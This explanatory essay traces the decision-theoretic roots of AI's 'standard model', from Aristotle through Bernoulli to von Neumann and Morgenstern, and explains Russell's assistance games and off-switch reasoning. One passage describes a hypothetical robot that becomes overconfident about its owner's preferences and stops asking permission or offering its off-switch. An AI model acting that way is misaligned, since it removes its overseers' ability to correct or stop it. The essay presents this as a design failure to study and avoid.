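# Bernoulli, expected utility and the origins of AI's "standard model"

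## What is AI's "standard model", and where does Russell say it came from?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A person following it gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how good that outcome would be. They then multiply each utility by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published an early version in 1738. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from a few axioms about preference, and it became a foundation of modern economics.

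Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote one of the main textbooks on artificial intelligence, believes that AI took its idea of a rational agent from this tradition and then misapplied it. In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell (2019) calls the resulting practice the "standard model", in which people build a machine that optimises, give it a fixed objective, and let it run. The model rests on a definition of human intelligence, that humans are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve what they want. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines, but a machine has no wants of its own, so its designers have to supply them.

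In the standard model, the objective can take various forms. In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) mentions problem-solving programs that receive a goal and a cost function and search for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest cost. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function, which scores each step, and learns from experience which behaviour produces the largest expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

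Russell finds the same model in four related fields. Control theorists, whose systems run jumbo jets and insulin pumps, minimise a cost function, which typically measures how far the system has strayed from the desired behaviour. Economists design policies to maximise the utility of individuals, the welfare of groups or the profit of corporations. Operations researchers, who work on logistics and manufacturing, maximise an expected sum of rewards over time. Statisticians minimise an expected loss, a measure of how bad their prediction errors are. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative, so the difference in vocabulary matters little. In each field, people specify the function before the optimising starts. AI could therefore have taken the model from any of them, which makes it harder to trace to a single source.

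Russell credits an early warning about the standard model to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) discussed checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. He worried about machines' speed as much as their purpose. A bottle factory owner who programs the factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns from war games whose rules of victory don't match what the country wants may choose a strategy that wins on points but loses the country. Russell quotes Wiener's conclusion that if we have no effective way to intervene once a machine is running, "the purpose put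 into the machine" had better be the one we truly want. Wiener demands a correct purpose because he assumes that nobody will be able to intervene, whereas Russell proposes giving the machine a reason to let people do so.

### From Aristotle to von Neumann

Russell tells the history because he thinks the standard model is a dead end and wants to retrace the steps that led there to find the wrong turn. He begins with the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle writes that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means." In Aristotle's examples, a doctor takes healing as the end and an orator takes persuasion, and each works backwards through the means until he reaches something he can do now. Russell takes from this passage that the end, which he interprets as what the person wants, is fixed and given, and that the rational action is the one that can be logically deduced, through a chain of steps,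 to produce that end "easily and best".

Deduction doesn't account for uncertainty. Russell's example is catching a 2:15 p.m. flight from Paris. Leaving home around 11:30 will probably be early enough. Leaving the day before makes missing the plane far less likely but means spending a night in the departure lounge, and logic alone cannot determine which plan is better. Nor can it rule out the plan of buying a lottery ticket, winning a million dollars and then buying a house, which would achieve the goal if it worked but hardly ever does.

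The mathematics of gambling supplied a rule for choosing when outcomes are uncertain. Russell mentions Gerolamo Cardano's work on dice in the 1560s, then the work on rational betting in seventeenth-century France by Blaise Pascal and the theologian and philosopher Antoine Arnauld. He compares two bets, one with a 20 per cent chance of $10 and the other with a 5 per cent chance of $100. The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability, so the first bet is worth 0.20 × $10 = $2 and the second 0.05 × $100 = $5. The rule is to choose the bet with the higher expected value, here the second. Russell argues that a bettor who faces the same pair over and over will end up with more money by following this rule, though that argument is weaker for a choice made only once.

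Bernoulli's contribution, in Russell's telling, was to replace money with utility, an inner measure of how much an outcome benefits a person, which grows more slowly than the money does. The rule keeps its shape. For an action *a* with *n* possible outcomes, the expected utility is

EU(*a*) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where p₁ is the probability of the first outcome if one does *a*, u₁ is the utility of that outcome, and so on. Put dollars in place of the u's and the formula gives expected value again. Putting utilities back in can reverse a choice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the utility of a prize is the square root of the number of dollars. Then $10 has a utility of about 3.16 and $100 a utility of 10. The first bet now scores 0.20 × 3.16 = 0.63, the second 0.05 × 10 = 0.50, and the safer bet wins.

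Von Neumann and Morgenstern come last in Russell's account. They proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Russell shortens this to say that a rational agent acts so as to maximise expected utility, and adds that AI has in many ways been about working out how to build such agents. But in the same article that Russell admires, Wiener wrote that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games might be suggestive about game-playing machines but did not describe them. He meant their theory of perfect play against a perfect opponent, which is a different part of their book from the utility axioms, so the remark does not refute Russell. It does show that someone close to events could see little of von Neumann's work in the most impressive learning program of the day.

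In the 2022 essay, Russell tells the whole story in two short paragraphs. He leaves out Cardano and Pascal and adds Pierre Rémond de Montmort, whom he credits with observing that a player in a game may have to act at random to keep an opponent from second-guessing him. The essay's claims are also more definite, which makes them easier to check. In the book, Arnauld is one of several French thinkers who began to study decisions in gambling, and "the mathematicians" came up with expected value. In the essay, Russell says that Arnauld himself proposed that we should act to maximise expected value, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern tied "all these ideas together".

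A claim of descent like this can be wrong if the earlier authors did not influence the later ones, or if they did but the meaning of "utility" changed while the formula stayed the same. Even if the influence is real and the meaning did not change, that would not prove that the fault Russell finds in AI came from the earlier work.

### Did Aristotle treat ends as fixed?

Cammack (2013) reports in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* that most scholars have agreed for a couple of generations that Aristotle did not mean what his sentence about ends and means appears to say. They argue that the Greek phrase translated as "means" is more literally "things toward the end", which might include deciding what the end consists in. Someone who wants to live well has to work out what living well would be, and what part friendship, honour or wealth should have in it, before looking for ways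 to achieve it. On this reading, the doctor takes healing for granted only while he is treating the patient. He had deliberated earlier about whether to become a doctor.

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues for the broader reading from another of Aristotle's remarks, that choices distinguish characters better than actions do. If choosing only meant finding means to an agreed end, it would mostly distinguish the competent from the incompetent. But if choice relates to different specifications of the human end, Wiggins reasons, a bad man's choices can reveal his misconceptions of that end. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, opposes this reading. He replies to Wiggins with an interpretation built on a highest end, which leaves practical wisdom the task of realising that end in particular circumstances.

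Cammack reads the passage literally. Aristotle says in several places that we do not deliberate about ends, and if settling what counts as the end were itself one of the "things toward the end", there would be no distinction between the two. When he inquires into happiness, he uses verbs such as "consider", "search for" and "define", never the verb for deliberating. Deliberation in his sense covers only practical matters within our power. Nature sets our ultimate ends, so we do not deliberate about them, though we can still reason about them in other ways.

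Neither reading gives Aristotle quite the view that Russell attributes to him. Wiggins's reading holds an end fixed only for a single deliberation, while Cammack's has human nature fix people's ends, regardless of what a particular person wants. On both readings, someone reasoning about what to do starts from some end and doesn't question it during that reasoning. A machine built on the standard model does the same, but has no other occasion to reconsider whether the end was the right one. Russell hedges his interpretation with "one might argue", and his complaint about AI doesn't depend on it.

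### What Russell rejects and what he keeps

Russell keeps expected utility despite this history. In his 2022 essay, he says that defining intelligence as success in achieving one's objectives is perfectly reasonable for humans, and that the mistake was transferring this definition to machines. It is irrational for people to deploy a machine with a fixed objective when there is a serious chance that the objective differs from their own. He objects to the machine treating its objective as settled and completely known.

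He proposes three principles in its place. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do. An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. The simplest version has one human, who knows her preferences, and one robot, which does not know them but must try to satisfy them. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might want, revises those probabilities as she acts, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The formula is the same as before, but the utilities are now hers, and the robot's probabilities cover what she wants as well as the state of the world. The robot still has one fixed instruction, which is to serve her preferences, whatever they turn out to be.

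A small case shows what changes. A robot has a plan that is worth +40 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. It can carry out the plan at once, drop it (worth 0), or show it to her and wait. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (−60) = 24 − 24 = 0

which is no better than doing nothing. If the robot waits, and she knows which case she is in, she lets the good plan go ahead and vetoes the bad one. Waiting is then worth

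0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24

So the robot does best by letting her stop it, and it reaches that result by maximising expected utility.

The example simplifies one of Russell's own, in which a robot called Robbie considers booking an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. The booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of +10. Waiting for her verdict has an expected value of +18, because there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and the booking is worth +30 on average when she does. Waiting is therefore better, even though the plan looks good on balance. Russell proves the general case in a note. Harriet's veto turns every negative outcome into zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged, so waiting can never be worth less than acting, and the two are equal only if the robot is already certain that the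 plan will not harm her.

Russell grants that a designer can average away uncertainty about an objective if the uncertainty can never be resolved. In the first example, the designer could work out that the plan is worth 0 on average and give the robot that single figure, so that it again has one definite objective. If the owner is out of reach and no sign of her wishes will ever come, this robot and one given both possibilities each value the plan at 0 and have no basis for choosing differently. Once she can answer, the first robot still computes 0 for waiting, because no reply of hers could change a value it treats as settled, while the second computes 24. For Russell, the main difference between the two models is therefore the flow of information about preferences from people to the machine while it is running. The standard model becomes an extreme special case, suitable where people can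 specify the relevant objective completely and correctly, as they can for a board game.

Russell also mentions a subtler move, which he calls a trick. Instead of saying that I am unsure what I like, I can say that I am sure I like likeable things but unsure which things are likeable. This moves the uncertainty from the objective to the world, where decision theorists have always allowed it. Russell considers this a poor excuse for AI's neglect of uncertainty about objectives. But he accepts that the two descriptions are formally equivalent, which supports the view that assistance games need no new theory of rational choice.

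The value of the veto depends on how well the person holding it judges. Suppose the owner in the first example judges wrongly with probability *e*, whichever case she faces. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 40 + 0.4 × *e* × (−60), or 24 − 48*e*, which falls to zero at *e* = 0.5, when her judgment is no better than a coin toss. Russell accepts that a self-driving car should therefore not let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the freeway. Asking can also have drawbacks, and then a robot that is nearly sure of the answer will go ahead without asking.

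The robot's starting beliefs are the harder problem. As Robbie learns what Harriet wants, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to her. That is harmless if its beliefs converge on her true preferences. But suppose Robbie starts out certain that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, when the true figure is 12. It will end up convinced that the figure is 25. By then it no longer asks permission or offers her the off-switch, and it resembles what Russell calls "the bad old AI systems with fixed objectives". His answer is for the robot to start by giving some probability to every preference a person could have, including preferences about things the designers never thought to list. In 2019 he knew of no working system that could do this.

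## Did Arnauld and Bernoulli propose what Russell credits them with?

In his 2022 essay, Russell credits Antoine Arnauld with the proposal that we should act to maximise expected value. In the notes to his book, he gives the source as the *Port-Royal Logic*, a textbook published anonymously in 1662, and lists Arnauld as its only author. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Port Royal Logic*, Arnauld was the main author but wrote it with Pierre Nicole, a fellow theologian. Pascal may have written the closing chapters on probability.

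### The Port-Royal Logic

In the last chapter of Part IV of *Logic, or the Art of Thinking*, on judging future events, Arnauld and Nicole complain that people look at the size of a benefit or harm and ignore how likely it is. They describe a princess who had heard of people crushed by a falling roof. She would not enter any house until someone had inspected the roof, and she thought everyone else imprudent. They say people buy lottery tickets by the same reasoning, because twenty thousand crowns for one crown sounds like a great advantage. They write that to judge "what is fit to be done", we have to consider the good or evil together with its probability, and weigh the two in proportion.

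They illustrate this with a game in which ten players stake a crown each and one of them takes everything. Each player can win nine crowns or lose one, which looks attractive until one notices that losing is nine times as likely as winning. In modern notation, a player's expected gain is

1/10 × 9 − 9/10 × 1 = 0

Arnauld and Nicole say games like this are as fair as games can be. They consider lotteries unjust because the organiser usually keeps a tenth of the money, so the players lose as a group and therefore individually.

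They then turn from gambling to other risks. They estimate that thunder kills at most one person in two million, and conclude that people who panic in a storm are far more afraid than the danger warrants. They make the same argument against people who ruin their comfort with health precautions and people who reject any business that carries a risk.

So Russell is right that they offer a rule for deciding what to do, and that the rule weighs outcomes by their probabilities. "Maximise" goes a little further than they do. They weigh the possible gains of one venture against its possible losses, but never tell the reader to work out a total for every option and pick the highest. Anyone who accepts their rule could easily go on to do that. Their chapter also seems to be the first text to use the word "probability" for something measurable, according to Hacking's *The art of thinking (1662)* (2006),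 a chapter of his history of probability.

Arnauld and Nicole cared most about what the rule implied for salvation. They argued that a small good can outweigh a large one if it is sufficiently more likely, but only when both are finite. Since no amount of worldly happiness can equal an infinite good, even the slightest improvement in one's chance of salvation is worth more than everything in this world, and the greatest folly is to spend one's life on anything else. This argument is close to Pascal's wager. Arnauld and Nicole relied on an infinite expectation to decide how to live, but half a century later, a coin game with an infinite expectation led several mathematicians to doubt the rule.

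### The coin game and the logarithm

Nicolas Bernoulli, a lawyer and mathematician, sent the problem to Montmort in September 1713. His letter, which opens the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, describes a player who throws a die until a six comes up, for prizes that might run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Later versions use a coin. Peter tosses it until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, doubling each time. The probability halves with each toss while the prize doubles, so every possible ending adds half a ducat to Paul's expectation:

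½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The sum is infinite. Yet any reasonable man, Nicolas observed, would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

His cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 with *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, published in the journal of the St. Petersburg Academy, which gave the game its name. The paper begins with a simpler case. A very poor man comes by a lottery ticket that will pay either twenty thousand ducats or nothing, with equal probability, so its expected value is ten thousand. Bernoulli thinks the poor man would do well to sell it for nine thousand, and that a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price. A rule based only on the ticket can't be right for both men. Bernoulli therefore replaces the amount of money with its utility, which depends on the circumstances of the person who receives it.

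To calculate anything, he needs to say how utility grows with wealth. He assumes that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already has. If *x* is the person's wealth, d*x* a small gain, d*y* the utility it adds and *b* a constant, then

d*y* = *b* d*x*/*x*

Adding up these small steps from a starting wealth of α gives

*y* = *b* log(*x*/α)

On this curve, every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, whether it takes someone from 100 ducats to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

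Bernoulli argues briefly for the assumption by comparing two people who live on the income from their fortunes, one of 100,000 ducats and the other of 100,000 half-ducats. He reasons that a ducat matters to the first as much as a half-ducat matters to the second, so a gain of one ducat gives the second person twice as much utility as it gives the first. This already supposes that only proportions matter, which is most of what he wants to show. He calls the assumption highly probable but allows exceptions. For example, a rich prisoner who has two thousand ducats and needs two thousand more to buy his freedom may value those two thousand ducats more than a poorer man would.

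Bernoulli counts the ability to earn as part of a person's wealth. A beggar who makes ten ducats a year would hardly give up begging for fifty ducats. If he would stop for a hundred, then by this definition his wealth is a hundred ducats.

The logarithm leads to a convenient rule for valuing a gamble. Work out the person's total wealth after each outcome, take the geometric mean of these amounts, weighted by their probabilities, and subtract the wealth he started with. Bernoulli does not apply the rule to the lottery ticket, but it is easy to do. To someone with wealth *w*, the ticket is worth

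√(*w* × (*w* + 20,000)) − *w*

which is about 1,318 ducats for an owner with 100 ducats and about 9,545 for one with 100,000. Buying it for nine thousand makes sense only for someone who has at least 49,500.

The rule also implies that nobody should accept a fair bet. If two players with a hundred ducats each stake fifty on an even chance, the gamble leaves each with the equivalent of √(50 × 150), or a little under 87 ducats, so each loses the equivalent of more than thirteen by playing. Bernoulli takes this as "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether". By his standard, all ten players in the game that Arnauld and Nicole thought perfectly equitable would be acting irrationally.

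Applied to the coin game, the rule gives a finite value that depends on how rich Paul is:

| Paul's wealth (ducats) | Value of the game to him (ducats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 10 | about 3 |
| 100 | about 4 |
| 1,000 | about 6 |

Paul would have to be enormously rich before it made sense for him to pay twenty. These figures are what the game is worth to him if he already has the right to play. The price he should pay to enter is slightly different, since paying it makes him poorer, but Bernoulli notes that the difference is negligible for a large fortune. The logarithm makes the expected utility of this game finite, but as Karl Menger pointed out in 1934, it is still infinite for similar games whose prizes grow fast enough.

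### Gabriel Cramer's earlier answer

Bernoulli acknowledged that the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer had solved the problem in a similar way several years before him. He learned of Cramer's theory from Nicolas after presenting his own paper. He printed a long extract from Cramer's 1728 letter at the end of the paper and called the agreement between their theories miraculous. Cramer explained the puzzle by saying that mathematicians value money in proportion to its quantity, while people of good sense value it in proportion to the use they can make of it.

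Cramer offered two solutions. In the first, any sum above 2²⁴ ducats, about 16.8 million, is worth no more to the player than 2²⁴. The first 24 tosses contribute half a ducat each, or 12 ducats in total. After that, the prize's value to the player stays at 2²⁴ while its probability keeps halving, so the remaining tosses contribute ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or 1 ducat. The game is therefore worth 13 ducats.

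Cramer admitted that this was not quite right, since a hundred million ducats do give more satisfaction than ten million, though not ten times as much. In his second solution, the satisfaction from a prize is the square root of its size. The expected satisfaction is

½ × √1 + ¼ × √2 + ⅛ × √4 + … = (2 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.71

and the sum of money that gives this much satisfaction is 1.71², or about 2.9 ducats. Cramer thought this closer than 13 to what ordinary people would say. He took the square root of the prize alone, so his answer is the same for a beggar and a banker. Bernoulli's logarithm applies to a person's total wealth, and that is what lets him advise the poor man and the rich man differently.

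### Russell's version of the paper

In an endnote, Russell says that Bernoulli's idea of utility arises from considering a merchant called Sempronius, who must choose between sending a valuable cargo in one ship and splitting it between two. Russell gives each ship a 50 per cent chance of sinking. Sempronius does appear in Bernoulli's paper, but Bernoulli says that one ship in ten is lost and that the coin game "inspired these thoughts". He applies the theory to the merchant only after setting it out.

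The change in the odds does not spoil Russell's point. Sempronius has 4,000 ducats' worth of goods at home and 8,000 abroad. The table gives the value to him of the goods abroad, first with Bernoulli's odds and then, by the same rule, with Russell's:

| Chance that a ship sinks | One ship | Two ships | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,751 | 7,033 | 7,200 |
| 50% | 2,928 | 3,445 | 4,000 |

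Splitting the cargo between two ships leaves its expected value unchanged but makes Sempronius better off in both cases. The advantage is larger with Russell's odds.

Bernoulli makes a stronger case for utility with another merchant, Caius, because this example involves both sides of a bargain. Caius has bought goods in Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles in St. Petersburg. Five ships in a hundred sink on the way, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800. He should refuse it if he goes by expected value, but under Bernoulli's rule he should buy it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles. An insurer following the same rule should offer it if he has at least about 14,243. A poorer merchant and a richer insurer can therefore both gain from a contract that lowers the merchant's expected wealth.

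Russell's own example is faithful to Bernoulli. He asked his graduate students what chance of winning a billion dollars would make them give up a guaranteed $10 million, and they answered around 50 per cent. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function gives almost exactly that figure for someone who owns $100,000, and about 35 per cent for someone who owns $1 million. The higher wealth might be closer to a Berkeley graduate student's if we count future earnings, as Bernoulli would.

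Russell also writes that utilities have to be inferred from the preferences a person exhibits, but that idea came later. Bernoulli assumes the shape of the curve and calculates what Paul should be willing to pay, without trying to infer Paul's utilities from his choices. The coin game gives him some evidence from behaviour, since nobody would pay much to play it, but many other curves, including Cramer's square root, would also explain that.

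### Fair prices and prudent choices

Russell presents Bernoulli's theory as an explanation of human behaviour. Historians dispute whether Bernoulli meant it that way, partly because expectation began as a legal idea. Teira, in *A note on the normative dimension of the St. Petersburg paradox*, traces this idea to the Spanish theologian Domingo de Soto, who argued in 1556 that a game is a kind of contract, much like insurance on a cargo. In a fair contract, each party's share of the profit had to be proportional to his risk. Soto left the exact price to the parties' prudence.

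Pascal and Christiaan Huygens expressed that proportion in arithmetic. Suppose two players have agreed that the first to win five rounds takes the stakes, but they have to stop when one has won three and the other only one. Pascal held that a fair division gives each player what he could rightfully expect, so that neither has a reason to prefer playing on. If the players are equally likely to win each round, the leader has a 13/16 chance of winning the game, so he should get 13/16 of the stakes.

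Huygens proved in 1657, without mentioning probability, that an equal chance of receiving *a* or *b* is worth (*a* + *b*)/2. In his proof, two players each stake *x* on an even game and agree that the winner will give the loser *b*. The winner keeps 2*x* − *b*, and for this to equal *a*, *x* must be (*a* + *b*)/2. Since the terms are the same for both players, this is a just price for a place in the game. Teira thinks Soto is the most likely source for Pascal's treatment, because their vocabulary and arguments are similar and because a friend of Pascal's, a jurist, could have told him about such debates.

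Nicolas Bernoulli had written his doctoral dissertation on the use of probability in law, and he saw the coin game as a problem about just prices. The rule Huygens had proved gave a price that nobody would pay. When Daniel sent him his solution, Nicolas replied in 1732 that the question was what one player owes another, in fairness, for the advantage he receives, not how much utility or pleasure a player gets from money. According to Daniel, Nicolas did not object to the theory as a way for a man to evaluate his own prospects, but thought that a judge would need something else.

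Nicolas had a point, because Daniel's rule makes the same game worth about three ducats to one player and six to a richer one, and a court could hardly set the price of a contract by asking how rich the buyer was. Daniel had instead worked out what a particular person should be willing to pay.

According to Teira, Lorraine Daston holds that Bernoulli moved expectation from law to economics by modelling how a gambler decides, with utility as a psychological variable, instead of calculating just prices. Teira himself argues that Bernoulli replaced the norm of fairness with the norm of prudence. Bernoulli writes that the matter calls for deliberation rather than judgment. In the Latin of Aquinas and Soto, judgment belonged to the law, while deliberation was the prudent choice of means to an end. Aristotle discusses this choice of means in the passage that Russell quotes. Bernoulli's wording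 is the closest his paper comes to a link with Aristotle, but the link is thin. Teira says it would be absurd to turn Bernoulli into a medieval philosopher because of it.

The tone of the paper favours Teira, because Bernoulli gives advice throughout. In his view, a man who risks his whole fortune is a simpleton, and a merchant who buys insurance when he is rich enough to do without it is too cautious. Bernoulli also says that his results agree perfectly with experience, but he seems to mean the experience of sensible people, whose habits he is putting into exact form. Daston's wider account allows for this reading, since she presents classical probability as an attempt to describe what it is to be reasonable. Such a theory describes how good decision-makers behave and sets that behaviour as a standard for everyone else.

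Teira also questions the word "utility". Bernoulli's Latin term is *emolumentum*, which ordinarily meant a benefit or gain, and in legal writing the financial advantage someone derives from property. Russell says Bernoulli suggested that utility is an "internal, subjective quantity". Bernoulli says only that it depends on a person's circumstances, and the circumstance he uses is how much the person owns. Pleasure and pain enter his paper mainly through Cramer's letter, which he quotes with approval. He may therefore have thought of utility in terms of pleasure and pain too, but his calculations do not require it.

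Arnauld and Nicole applied expectation to individual choices before Bernoulli did. They still use the language of contracts when they call one game equitable and a lottery unjust. But they also tell someone frightened by thunder to decide how afraid to be by weighing the harm by its probability, and that person has no contract with anybody and no price to settle. Russell is therefore right to put Port-Royal before Bernoulli in the history of decision rules. Port-Royal may not have influenced Bernoulli, though, since the predecessors he names on this problem are Nicolas, Montmort and Cramer.

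Some critics think Bernoulli was wrong to introduce utility at all. The physicist Ole Peters argued in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019) that economists should look at how one person's wealth grows over time instead of averaging over possible outcomes. Consider a bet that adds 50 per cent to your wealth on heads and takes away 40 per cent on tails. Its expected value is a gain of 5 per cent. But one head and one tail together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if you keep playing you will almost certainly end up with next to nothing. You can see that the bet is bad without using utility. You would also refuse it if you followed Bernoulli's logarithmic rule, because when gains and losses compound, maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is the same as maximising long-run growth. The economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang disputed Peters's criticism in a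 2020 reply. Expected utility theory does not need to assume that an average over outcomes matches one person's experience over time. It also allows two people with the same wealth to differ in how much risk they will accept, and it applies to choices made only once, such as whether to sell a lottery ticket for nine thousand ducats.

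## Is von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility the same thing as Bernoulli's?

Bernoulli published his theory in 1738, but the historian of economics Ivan Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, dates its arrival in economics to the 1870s. Most economists accepted it, with some reservations, until the 1910s. It then became less popular, and by the early 1940s it had few supporters. Von Neumann and Morgenstern revived the formula in 1944, but they derived their utilities differently.

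### Who still knew Bernoulli?

William Stanley Jevons, an English economist, helped to found the theory of marginal utility, which concerns the benefit a person gets from one more unit of something. He was well placed to take up Bernoulli's idea, but Taylor (2024), in *Marginal Utility and New Saint Petersburg Paradoxes*, says that Jevons never read the 1738 paper. Baccini, in *Uncertainty and information*, says that Jevons found Bernoulli's hypothesis self-evident. Both could be right, because Pierre-Simon Laplace had restated the theory in 1812 and nineteenth-century books on probability repeated his version, so Jevons could have known the idea without reading Bernoulli's Latin paper. Jevons wrote that people choose by almost unconsciously multiplying "the quantity of feeling attaching to every future event" by its probability.

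Alfred Marshall, from whose *Principles of Economics* the next generation learned the subject, credited Bernoulli with the idea that equal percentage increases in income bring equal satisfaction. But he discussed expected utility only in a footnote and an appendix, and thought measuring it belonged to "Hedonics, and not properly to Economics". Others rejected the theory outright. The French mathematician Antoine Cournot called it arbitrary. Francis Edgeworth, an economist who had written a good deal on probability, thought a probability was a frequency in a long series of events, and concluded that it could not guide a single choice.

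In the 1930s and 1940s, economists rebuilt their theories on preferences alone. Quiggin (2002) writes in *Expected utility* that this got rid of utility "seemingly once and for all". To explain what people buy, economists only needed to know which things people preferred, not by how much. But expected utility also depends on how much more people prefer one thing to another. Suppose a chess player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. Utilities of 10, 6 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 4 and 0. In both cases, an even chance of a win or a loss has an expected utility of 5, so she should take a certain draw if a draw is worth 6 and gamble if it is worth 4.

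### Menger's game

Bernoulli's logarithm also had the mathematical problem that Karl Menger, a Viennese mathematician and the son of the economist Carl Menger, pointed out in 1934. Suppose the prize for a first head on toss *n* is e^(2^*n*) ducats, where e is about 2.718. The natural logarithm of this prize is 2^*n*, and its probability is 1/2^*n*, so each possible ending adds 1 to the expected utility:

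| First head on toss | Probability | Prize (ducats) | Logarithm of prize | Probability × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 7.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 55 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2,981 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8.9 million | 16 | 1 |

The sum is infinite again. The same method works against any unbounded utility function, meaning one that can exceed any finite number if the prize is large enough. For each *n* there is some prize with a utility of at least 2^*n*, and a game with those prizes has infinite expected utility. Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit. Cramer's cap on the value of money set such a limit, but his square root and Bernoulli's logarithm have none.

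In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Ole Peters (2011), the critic of expected utility who prefers to average over time, argues that Menger mistakenly counted the utility of the prizes but not the utility a player gives up by paying for a ticket. On Bernoulli's curve this loss grows without limit as the price approaches everything the player owns, so nobody who follows Bernoulli would pay his whole fortune to play. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that Menger's proof works if we compare playing the game with receiving an arbitrarily large sum. Menger's conclusion therefore stands. Bernoulli's poor man already had his lottery ticket and only had to decide whether to sell it. If he held a ticket for Menger's game and valued money by its logarithm, he would refuse a trillion ducats for it, even though he would have a 15 in 16 chance of winning less than nine million.

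Menger did not think that the shape of the utility curve explained everything. According to *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*, he believed that most people give too little weight to very small and very large probabilities and too much to those in between. Bernoulli's formula uses the probabilities unchanged, so it cannot account for this.

### From Vienna to the axioms

Menger's paper contains a limit on utility and some doubts about how people treat probabilities, neither of which is a step towards the axioms behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Morgenstern certainly knew the paper, though, and von Neumann could easily have heard of it. In *The role of uncertainty in economics*, Menger (1979) recalls that he had essentially finished the paper by 1923 and presented it to the Viennese Economic Society in 1927. The editor of the Vienna economics journal rejected it for having too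 many formulas, but Morgenstern published it after he took over as editor. Both Morgenstern and von Neumann also lectured at Menger's mathematical colloquium. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, says that Menger encouraged von Neumann to look for axioms, but it cites no document for this.

Morgenstern recalled in 1976 that when he and von Neumann had written the axioms down, von Neumann stood up and asked in astonishment whether nobody had seen this before. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician whom Russell's history leaves out, had already seen it. He wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926 and died in 1930, a year before it was published.

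Ramsey set out to measure a person's beliefs and her utilities together, using only her preferences. He begins with an event she considers as likely as not. He can identify one by checking that she doesn't care whether she wins a prize if the event happens or wins the same prize if it doesn't. Bets on this event let him put outcomes on a numerical scale, which he then uses to measure her other beliefs. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 6 and 10. If she finds the middle one as good as a bet that gives her the best outcome if it rains and the worst if it doesn't, she must think the probability of rain is 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured only utilities and took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage derived both from preferences in 1954, and he acknowledged Ramsey.

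### The theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed numerical utilities because the players in their games sometimes have to choose a strategy at random, and comparing random strategies means comparing averages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, stated their axioms in 1944 and added the proof in the second edition of 1947. The axioms concern a person's preferences between lotteries with a finite number of outcomes. Economists now usually list four:

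- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, she prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, then some chance of L, with N otherwise, is exactly as good to her as M.
- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a chance of L to the same chance of M, provided that she gets the same thing, N, whenever that chance fails.

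If her preferences obey all four, we can give each outcome *x* a utility u(*x*) such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. These utilities are unique except for their zero point and unit. If u works, then so does *a*u + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ only in their zero point and unit. Temperatures of 0, 50 and 100 degrees Celsius are 32, 122 and 212 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither scale is more correct.

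This freedom already separates the new utility from Bernoulli's. He said that a ducat gives one person twice as much utility as it gives another who is twice as rich. This comparison has no meaning in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because we can choose the unit separately for each person.

The theorem doesn't solve Menger's problem either. It covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, so it excludes his game and allows utility to be unbounded. If we extend the axioms to games like his, we have to bound utility. Otherwise, some game would have infinite expected utility, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it would be better than any ordinary prize. That would violate continuity, which requires some chance of playing the game to be exactly as good as the prize.

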